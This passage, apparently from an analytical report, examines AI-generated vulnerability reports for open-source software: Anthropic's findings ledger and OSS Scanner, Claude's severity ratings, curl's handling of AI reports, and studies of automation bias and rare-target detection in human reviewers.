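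The share of reviewed findings that were valid also rose over time, from 91% before May to about 96% of the 4,476 that firms reviewed between May and November. Newer models may have made fewer mistakes, or Anthropic may have sent the firms a different mix of candidates. Based on the reviews alone, anywhere from 16% to 99% of all 37,966 candidates could be real, and only a random sample of the unreviewed ones would narrow that range much.

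### Claude's severity ratings and other people's

Reviewers disagreed with Claude about severity much more often than about whether a flaw existed. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and reviewers had assessed by May:

- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and high or critical;
- 493 (28.1%) were real but less severe;
- 165 (9.4%) were not real.

For every false alarm, three real flaws had inflated ratings. At the earlier price of $120 an hour, a full day's review of each finding would cost about $1,500 per confirmed high or critical flaw. That is well worth paying if missing one costs $6,000. The cost would have been only $960 if all of Claude's high and critical ratings had been correct.

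Maintainers seem to rate severity more strictly than the firms. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared the findings in Anthropic's ledger that had ratings from both Claude and a maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, while the firms upheld them for 69% of the real flaws they reviewed.

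In May, Claude rated only 27% of all candidates as high or critical. The share in Garrity's comparison, nine out of ten, is much higher largely because Anthropic prioritises severe findings for review and reporting.

That selection also affects the gap. If Claude overrated and underrated flaws equally often, the firms would see most of the overrated flaws, because those have high ratings, but very few of the underrated ones. The comparison would then show a large bias towards high ratings even though Claude had none overall. Maintainers also usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so Garrity's comparison leaves out many flaws that they thought too minor for one. Including those flaws would probably have widened the gap.

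Garrity suspects that Claude gives each flaw a generic rating, without instructions from a severity specialist. The ledger doesn't include the separate scores, such as ease of attack and access required, that would show where the ratings diverge. Some of the difference may come from context. For example, a maintainer knows whether users can feed untrusted files to a function, while a model reading the code may have to assume that they can.

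When Claude overrates a flaw, reviewers lose time they could have spent on other candidates, but they eventually correct the rating. They may never reach a flaw that Claude underrates. If Claude gives a medium rating to a flaw that would let an attacker take over a server, that flaw joins the thousands of lower-rated candidates that the firms have barely started reviewing. Neither comparison can measure how often this happens.

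### OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked findings to open-source projects that sign up. The main reason given in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) is that the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its models had found more than 29,000 candidates in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic also argues that the models have improved enough for maintainers to want the reports. On CyberGym, the benchmark that Microsoft also used for MDASH, the share of vulnerabilities that language models found rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

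A core maintainer signs up by submitting a pull request with the address of the code, a contact and instructions for building the software. Anthropic then scans the project and emails a bundle of reports. Each report contains an explanation, a way to reproduce the problem and, where possible, the change that introduced it and a suggested patch (KIberblick, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). Before Anthropic sends the reports, AI agents cross-check the findings, but no person reviews them. Later scans look for new flaws and for ones that earlier scans missed.

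Maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity. This might reduce both "won't fix" findings and inflated severity ratings, since many of these come from misunderstanding what a project is supposed to protect against. Maintainers can also pause the reports or leave the service.

The early evidence on the quality of the reports is good. The 97 findings that the penetration testers assessed came from an early version of OSS Scanner. A wolfSSL developer said that 72 of the 74 reports his project had received were valid, though only five became CVEs. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation considered Anthropic's reports, including its raw model output, as good as human reports and sometimes better.

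Anthropic chose the testers, who normally check its own reports. KIberblick points out that the 97 findings were all high or critical, while much of the work of triage involves less severe ones. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent the data-transfer project curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email and rated 44 of them low. The test therefore covered hardly any findings of the kind that curl received.

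The two-threshold rule partly supports skipping the firms. At the earlier prices, a check costs $60 and a false report does $300 of harm. If 94% of findings are real, reporting a finding unchecked costs about $17 on average, much less than the check. If a duplicate does as much harm as a false report, the results for the 97 findings raise that average to $37, still less than $60. But if only half of the lower-rated findings are real, reporting one unchecked costs $150 on average, so someone should check it first.

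Besides deciding whether a flaw is real, a firm saves maintainers time by merging duplicates, correcting the severity and writing a clear report. The rule leaves out this extra work. It also adds up the burden on everyone without considering who bears it. The firms work for Anthropic, while many maintainers are volunteers, and the service's terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and suggested patch. According to KIberblick, the terms limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000.

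Anthropic uses OSS Scanner to report findings unchecked, but for the project this is a form of escalation, because a maintainer has to do the check that a firm would have done. This can be an improvement if the maintainer is better at it, since someone who knows the code may need minutes to judge a flaw that an outsider would spend hours reproducing. Research on learning to defer supports this kind of choice.

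The service works only if a project's maintainer has time to handle the findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high- and critical-severity flaws. KIberblick objects that this helps the projects that need it least. A library that two people maintain in their evenings still has to wait for a firm to get to its findings, even if many other programs depend on it.

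Sending such a library dozens of unchecked reports would probably make things worse, though. The service could still help it indirectly if projects with more staff check their own findings and Anthropic has the firms spend the time this saves on small projects. The scanner's repository had only nine projects two days after the launch, so its effect on the firms' queue was probably small at first.

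### VulnCheck's criticism

The harshest public assessment of the results comes from VulnCheck. It sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge other sources of such data, and its articles end by advertising its products. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes four main points, using Anthropic's ledger of 2 November:

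- Of 37,966 findings, the ledger marks only 217 as fixed, just 15 more than in September.
- It marks about 1,654 as duplicates, up from 2, and 419 as withdrawn.
- The true-positive rate nevertheless rose to 94.2%.
- OSS Scanner moves the work of checking onto maintainers.

Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when his article on the criticism appeared, but the company's published figures and definitions contradict some of the critics' points.

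The ledger's count of fixes is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the ledger's 217 fixes with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 patched findings, including those 217. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and the ledger 202. The dashboard's count therefore rose by 208 over the period in which VulnCheck reports only 15 more fixes. Anthropic doesn't explain why the two counts differ so much, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify the larger one.

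The fix rate also depends on the denominator. VulnCheck divides the number of fixes by the total number of candidates, including those that were never reported to maintainers and so couldn't have led to a fix through a report.

| Count of fixes | Share of all 37,966 candidates | Share of the 5,087 reported findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger: 217 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Dashboard: 629 | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The number of patches is the most useful of these figures for judging what happens to reports, and it is still low. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for this. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication, some projects fix flaws without an announcement, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first reason now explains less, because the 90 days have passed for those reports. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were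 for flaws in those reports, nearly 1,000 reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of those were probably duplicates, but the backlog is clearly more than a short delay.

Maintainers are also acknowledging a smaller share of the reports, down from 91% as of May to 71% as of November. By contrast, companies that used Claude Security to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to companies being able to fix their own code immediately, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers.

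In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it repeats an issue that someone else had already found, but a withdrawal can also mean that Anthropic retracted the finding or merely edited its details. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore evidence of poor de-duplication, which still took up maintainers' time, but not of late reporting. VulnCheck is mostly mistaken in taking the increase in duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

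The duplicates also don't contradict the 94.2%, because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as valid and many of the duplicates seem never to have gone through a firm. VulnCheck has better reason to doubt that the rate measures how useful the reports are to maintainers.

It also counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws. The CVE count leaves out fixes that were never assigned a CVE. The number of exploited flaws is hard to interpret, because flaws are reported privately so that they can be fixed before attackers use them.

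The ledger lets outsiders check only part of the process. Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from a finding's details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the details haven't changed. The ledger doesn't cover the 367 findings that the firms judged invalid, or the candidates that nobody has reviewed. Outsiders can therefore look for mistakes among the reported findings, but they can't find real flaws that a firm wrongly rejected.

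### Shorter deadlines for confirmed flaws

Publication dates put more pressure on maintainers. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress on a fix can ask for another 14 days. If they disagree with Anthropic about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts their rating, so differences between Claude's ratings and theirs can affect how long they have before publication.

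Unchecked reports from OSS Scanner have no such deadline. Under Anthropic's rule at launch, a 90-day period might begin if Anthropic later validated a finding and notified the maintainers. The lack of a deadline is fair to projects that may be reading false alarms, but KIberblick points out that a real flaw can then get lost among many reports, with nobody following it up.

IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) explains that Anthropic shortened the deadlines because the old 90-day limit was based on the assumptions that a flaw would stay secret for a long time and that few other researchers would find it independently. AI has made both assumptions less safe. The same reasoning applies to the 28,400 candidates still waiting for a review or a report. If attackers with similar models can find the real flaws among them, each month in the queue adds to the expected loss, and reporting a probable flaw unchecked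 becomes more attractive than waiting until a firm has time to review it.

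## The curl project as a receiver of AI findings

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 45 reports to curl, a free command-line tool for transferring data over the internet. Many other programs use its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and many other products. No company owns the project, and a team of seven handles its security reports. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others might have only three hours a week for it.

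### What a report costs the people who check it

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that each report takes three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each. The total is 1.5 to 12 hours of work, or $180 to $1,440 at the $120 an hour used earlier, compared with the $60 assumed in the examples of the two-threshold rule. By October 2026, his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), gave the time as "hours to days per issue".

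The curl team can either check a report or ignore it. If a check cost $1,440 and a missed flaw cost $6,000, a report would be worth checking only if it had at least a 24% chance of being real. The share of curl's reports that turn out to be real has usually been lower than that. The team checks them anyway, which makes sense if a serious flaw in 30 billion installations would cost far more than $6,000.

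The senders do very little of this work. In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg describes people passing on whatever an AI told them and leaving the team with a couple of hours of work each time. Two years earlier, the sender of a report with any substance had spent some time on it too. In his slides, he quotes an example from Contrast Security, where an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each finding would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

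### From invented reports to real bugs

curl began paying rewards for vulnerability reports through the platform HackerOne in April 2019. By about the end of 2023, it had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities and 77 (19%) mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were neither, but the team could usually reject them quickly.

Language models made bad reports harder to recognise. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes one from 28 December 2023 about a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It was detailed and in good English, and it included a proposed fix. He read the code three times and questioned the sender repeatedly, then closed the report that afternoon because there was no overflow. His slides examine another such report, in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugger output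 were all invented.

In 2025, Stenberg started asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent "AI slop", his term for these reports. OSnews quotes him as saying that the project had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help. By early July, about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop and about 5% described real vulnerabilities. According to his email of 20 December 2025, the team received 12 reports in one week that month and confirmed none. Yet AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication the week before. AI was already useful for finding flaws in curl, but many reporters evidently weren't checking its output.

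The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, but went back to HackerOne a month later, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of private reports and partly because curl couldn't publish the reports it rejected there.

Fewer reports arrived in February, though some were still slop. From March, the volume rose well above its 2025 level, and quality improved too. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as before 2025. Better AI tools are probably the main reason for the change, since people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Ending the bounty may also have helped.

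By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. The table uses Stenberg's 2025 estimate of the time each report takes.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 2 | about 7 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | about 5% | about 15% |
| Hours of checking per week | 3–24 | 11–84 |
| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–80 |

Precision tripled, so the team did a third as much checking for each real vulnerability, but its weekly workload more than tripled. A sender who looked only at precision would think the situation had improved.

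The table also leaves out the work of fixing a confirmed flaw, tracing when it entered the code and writing an advisory for users. curl fixed 50 vulnerabilities in three releases between June and October 2026, about a fifth of all those in its nearly 30-year history. In May, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports.

### Why a correct report may not describe a vulnerability

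The team can reject an invented report as soon as someone notices that the function doesn't exist or the crash doesn't happen. A report of a real bug can take longer to reject, because the team has to work out whether an attacker could use the bug to harm anyone and whether curl's documentation already warns against the situation in which it occurs. In his slides, Stenberg describes such reports as polished and technically correct but "often wrong about security". They are right often enough that the team can't ignore them.

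Two bugs involving a stray dot in a web address show the difference. In one, a website whose address ended in a dot, such as `example.co.uk.`, could set a cookie for everything under `co.uk`. A cookie is a small piece of data that a program stores and sends back to a site. One site shouldn't be able to set a cookie for thousands of unrelated sites, and the team treated this as a vulnerability.

The other bug involved hostnames that start with a dot, as in `https://.example.com/`. curl could wrongly accept a certificate for such a hostname, which might let an impostor pose as the real site. But DNS doesn't allow these names, so someone would first have to add the name by hand on the victim's computer or network. The impostor would also need a particular kind of certificate. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but decided it was too unlikely to hurt anyone to need a CVE number.

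The person who had reported the bug appealed the rejection to MITRE, the organisation that helps run the CVE catalogue. Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that MITRE asked him to explain the decision in February, May and June before agreeing with it. A maintainer who rejects a correct report may therefore have to defend that decision for months, even after fixing the bug.

Calling every such bug a vulnerability to be safe would make work for security teams around the world, who have to check whether each CVE affects them and update their software. curl's team doesn't do that work, but Stenberg thinks the team should take it into account. In the two-threshold rule, the work counts toward *a*, the loss from acting on a false finding.

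curl's disclosure policy lists many kinds of bug that usually don't count. One is a crash that a malicious server can cause, if nothing worse happens. Such a server can already disrupt a transfer by stalling, and programs that use curl have to cope with that anyway. A reproducible crash, which counted as proof of a flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge, may therefore not be a vulnerability in curl. The policy also excludes most problems that arise only when a program uses curl in a way its documentation doesn't support.

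Applying these rules still takes judgement. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability but retracted the confirmation the same afternoon, calling the issue "just a bug".

### What Anthropic's models reported

curl received its first scan by Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Someone with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, the team agreed with only one, which it rated low. One was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

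The scan also listed about 20 bugs that the model didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and barely any were false positives. Stenberg presumed that the threshold for certainty was high. That may have reduced the scan's coverage. curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, only one of which this scan had found. Most of the others were probably already in the code that Mythos had read.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, though he acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry instead credited curl's robust security. Curl's security is part of the explanation, but the 17 other vulnerabilities in the June release show that there was still plenty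 to find.

The OSS Scanner reports arrived on 5 November. VulnCheck counted 34 that curl had published by 9 November. The curl team had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Stenberg's count in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, from 18 November, covers all 45 reports.

| Scan | Presented as vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
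|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

All five confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity. One of the four reports in the last column suggested a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

Of the 45 reports to curl, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate for real bugs. VulnCheck argues that curl's rejections cast doubt on Anthropic's rate, but that rate also counts bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. All 45 reports were presented as vulnerabilities, and by that standard the scanner's precision was only 11%. The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the rejected reports might have passed earlier in the year.

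Even at the lowest of Stenberg's 2025 estimates, assessing the 45 reports would have taken about 68 hours, or nearly 14 hours for each minor vulnerability. The team also got 36 ordinary bugs to fix, but Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find bugs no user has run into. He wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

But OSS Scanner had also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the flaw, a use-after-free in uploads. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl later wrote the server's data into memory it had already released. In rare conditions, the attacker could then run code on the victim's computer, though a crash was much more likely. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the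 report and its working demonstration "awesome".

This one flaw could justify checking all the others. Checking the September report and the 45 from November would have cost about $66,000 if each took the maximum of 12 hours, which is little compared with the damage a serious flaw in such widely used software could do. But a few maintainers do the work, while most of the benefit goes to curl's users.

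### What the project's responses give up

Ending the bounty removed a reason to send careless reports, but also a reason for skilled researchers to examine curl, and Stenberg accepted that some of them might leave. The rewards had averaged about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability. When only one report in twenty was real, checking reports cost at least $3,600 per real vulnerability, more than the average reward.

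The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. The maintainers rested and caught up on features they had been neglecting. Anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait until August to report it, which gave attackers more time to find it too. Stenberg wrote afterwards that he didn't yet know whether anyone had taken advantage of the delay, but that he would be surprised if they had. He also expected a rush of delayed reports, but in mid-August they were still arriving fairly slowly.

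Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub. High- and critical-severity reports stay private. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work per report. Outsiders can comment on whether a bug is a vulnerability, suggest fixes and look for similar mistakes nearby.

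The project gives up secrecy in return. Attackers can read about a flaw as soon as someone reports it, but most users get the fix only in the next release, perhaps several weeks later. Stenberg considers this acceptable for less serious flaws. The greater danger is that someone underrates a severe flaw and posts it in public. He says this basically never happens, because researchers don't understate their findings. But his experience is largely with people who wanted a reward or recognition, so it may be a poor guide to an automated scanner's ratings. If Tong had rated the September flaw as medium under the new rule, a working demonstration would have been public before most users had the fix.

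Public reports also make wrong rejections easier to correct. When the team decides that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, it gives the report a label that anyone can see and dispute.

Another response is to set a stricter threshold for treating a bug as a low-severity vulnerability. This saves curl and its users the work that comes with a CVE, but a few people with unusual setups may not hear about a flaw that affects them. The team still fixes the bug, though users who install only security updates may wait longer for the fix. Stenberg has considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter could appeal and get a CVE from someone else.

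### AI reviewers on curl's own side

Stenberg does not want to ignore AI findings, because leaving real flaws in place would make users less safe. He considers AI-powered analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier kind. They can compare code with its comments, check it against the rules of the protocols it implements, and examine versions for systems that the project can't easily test. He thinks a project that doesn't use them leaves its flaws for attackers to find. In his slides, he describes AI as "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context.

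The project therefore runs AI scanners on its existing code and uses GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code to review pull requests. In *A human in control*, Stenberg writes that human reviewers are much better overall, but that the AI reviewers often find another problem or two after the humans have no more objections. The maintainers still decide what to merge.

The AI reviewers also make mistakes, but these take curl much less work to handle than a mistaken vulnerability report. A developer already working on the change can easily dismiss a wrong comment, and nobody has to decide whether the problem deserves a CVE or defend that decision to MITRE. If the bug is real, the project can fix it before it reaches any user.

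## How well people judge flagged findings

In experiments, people who check a machine's findings are often wrong, although the two-threshold rule rests on the assumption that a human check settles whether a finding is real. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily even when other information contradicts it, leads reviewers to accept false findings. Alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after many false ones, leads them to dismiss real findings. These errors don't cancel out, because a reviewer can wrongly accept one finding and wrongly dismiss the next.

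### Developers judging findings with AI explanations

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI explanations help people judge a static analyser's findings. Twenty-four participants, ten of them software developers, used two versions of a plugin that explains each finding. In the newer version, an AI agent had to consult the codebase and the analyser's rule before answering. With each version, participants had 15 minutes to mark up to five findings as real, false or unsure. About half of the findings were false.

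On average, they judged 46% of findings correctly with the old version of the plugin and 53% with the new one, a difference that could be chance. These figures count "unsure" as an error. Without the unsure answers, accuracy was 56% and 63%, not much better than tossing a coin. The choice of findings mattered more than the plugin version, since accuracy was 41% on one set and 64% on the other.

Specialists would probably do better. Fourteen of the 24 participants had never used a static analyser, and the median decision took 3.5 minutes, far less than the half hour assumed in the earlier examples. Still, 20 participants wanted the developer to keep the final judgement.

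### When people follow the machine

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

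Medical AI in real use makes far fewer mistakes than that, so the experiment shows that readers can be misled, but not how often they are in practice. Many security scanners make more mistakes, but people have little reason to trust a scanner whose findings are mostly false. Automation bias is more likely with a precise scanner, such as Anthropic's, where 94.2% of reviewed findings were valid.

Accepting a false finding usually does less harm than trusting a scan that missed a real flaw. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people look less carefully where the AI has flagged nothing.

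Developers also let a machine direct their attention. In the experiment described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review to start from. Those who had one tended to look where it pointed instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more low-severity issues than the others but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. (AI auditors have a similar weakness, as the tests with false assurances showed.)

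Training may not prevent this. Sánchez cites a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with difficult written cases, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

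### What false alarms do to reviewers

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had 51 people, many of them students, act as junior security analysts. They judged alerts about accounts that logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time, and escalated the ones that looked like attacks. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other, which is the same share as at the loose setting in the earlier example.

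The second group took about 40% longer. The median precision of its escalations was 33%, compared with 80% in the first group, but its members didn't necessarily judge worse, because they saw more false alarms. Someone who escalates 83% of real attacks and 25% of false alarms would have a precision of 77% in the first group and 35% in the second. Members of both groups made the right decision about three quarters of the time.

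The experiment found no clear sign of alarm fatigue either. The median participant escalated 83% of real attacks in the first group and 86% in the second. The averages were 78% and 69%, but that difference could be due to chance. One participant reported escalating doubtful alerts so that no threat would go unnoticed. Sessions lasted only about an hour, and months of false alarms could have a stronger effect. Layman and Roden also cite an earlier phishing experiment in which detection fell at a false-alarm rate of 99%.

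### Why people miss rare flaws

Rarity can make people miss targets even when false alarms aren't annoying them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Expert mammographers showed the same effect in a study covered in HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. They missed 12% of cancers when they were common and 30% of the same cancers when they were as rare as in ordinary screening.

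Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't clearly change. In the terms used for automated reviewers, they moved to a stricter operating point on the same ROC curve. Professional experience didn't reliably protect against this shift. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat too high.

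In most of these comparisons, the rare targets appeared in 2–5% of trials. The two-threshold rule sends people many findings with about the same chance of being real, so reviewers may dismiss some real flaws they would have recognised in a queue where more of the findings were real.

Feedback after every answer made people even stricter, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they start counting doubtful items as targets. Layman and Roden's participants got no feedback, which may be one reason they kept escalating. Security reviewers hear about their false reports far more often than about real flaws they dismissed, which would tend to make them stricter.

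The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also increased false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), however, argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people avoid most misses of rare targets if they can correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

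In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the other targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. Most of the gain was for the kind of target common in the extra trials. Airport scanners similarly project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of simulated breast screening, inserted test cases worked no better than having two people read each image.

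A security team could add known real flaws to its review queue to help reviewers spot similar ones and to measure what share of the added flaws they recognise. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the added flaws should resemble the ones the team most needs to catch, because adding injection flaws, for example, might not help reviewers spot cryptography mistakes.

### Breast screening with one or two readers

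Sweden's MASAI trial tested the use of AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

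*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports "interval cancers", which are cancers missed at screening but found before the next round. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
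| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | – | 44% lower |

The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the rate rose by more than 20%, and it didn't. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Because the software also marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the benefit of routing from that of better detection.

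At least one radiologist read each examination in MASAI, so the trial is good evidence for giving low-scoring cases less human attention, but no evidence for dropping them.

The result could be weaker for code than for mammograms. The rate of breast cancer in a population changes slowly, so a score that worked on one year's images should still work on the next year's. But the share of real flaws varies between projects and over time, and *X-LocVul* showed that a threshold can stop working on later code. In addition, MASAI's readers were trained radiologists doing a familiar task, while a security reviewer may have to judge an unfamiliar program.

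The biggest difference is in follow-up. The researchers could count missed cancers because many were diagnosed within two years. A missed flaw can stay in a program for decades, and the first person to find it may be an attacker who tells nobody. Without a count of missed flaws, a security team could cut its workload by 44% and not know whether it was missing more of them.

England began a larger test in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are to take part over three years.

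### The routing rule for a reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose a reviewer recognises only a share s of the real flaws they check and dismisses the rest. Dropping a finding still costs pV on average, where p is the probability that it is real and V is the loss from missing it. Escalating it now costs h for the check plus p(1 − s)V for the real flaws that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. Dropping is therefore cheaper when

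pV < h + p(1 − s)V, that is, when p < h/(sV).

The average s in Layman and Roden's group with 86% false alarms was close to 0.7. With s = 0.7, h = $60 and V = $6,000, the lower threshold rises from 0.01 to 60/4,200, or about 0.014. A less reliable check is worth less, so a finding needs a slightly higher chance of being real to justify the check.

The upper threshold moves much further. Reporting a finding unchecked costs (1 − p)a, where a is the $300 loss from a false report. This is cheaper than escalating when

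p > (a − h) / (a + (1 − s)V),

which is 240/2,100, or about 0.11. With a perfect reviewer, it was 0.8.

| Probability that the finding is real | Cost of dropping | Cost of reporting unchecked | Cost of escalating, s = 1 | Cost of escalating, s = 0.7 | Cheapest with s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | $72 | $296 | $60 | $82 | drop |
| 0.07 | $420 | $279 | $60 | $186 | escalate |
| 0.5 | $3,000 | $150 | $60 | $960 | report |
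| 0.9 | $5,400 | $30 | $60 | $1,680 | report |

A finding with an even chance of being real should therefore be reported without going to this reviewer. The reviewer would prevent some false reports, which cost $300 each, but would also dismiss 30% of the real flaws, at a cost of $6,000 each. This calculation assumes that maintainers recognise every real flaw they receive. If they also miss 30%, the upper threshold is still only about 0.15. The formula also leaves out false findings that the reviewer wrongly accepts, which make the check even less valuable.

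A team that won't report anything unchecked can have a second person review what the first one dismisses, as Tencent does. A finding that started with a 7% chance of being real still has about a 2.2% chance after the first reviewer dismisses it. That is above the lower threshold of 1.4%, so a second check is worthwhile. By the same calculation, a second check is worthwhile for any dismissed finding that started above about 4.6%. The team would then use the score to decide between one reviewer and two, as in MASAI. A second check helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

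### How a longer queue affects judgement

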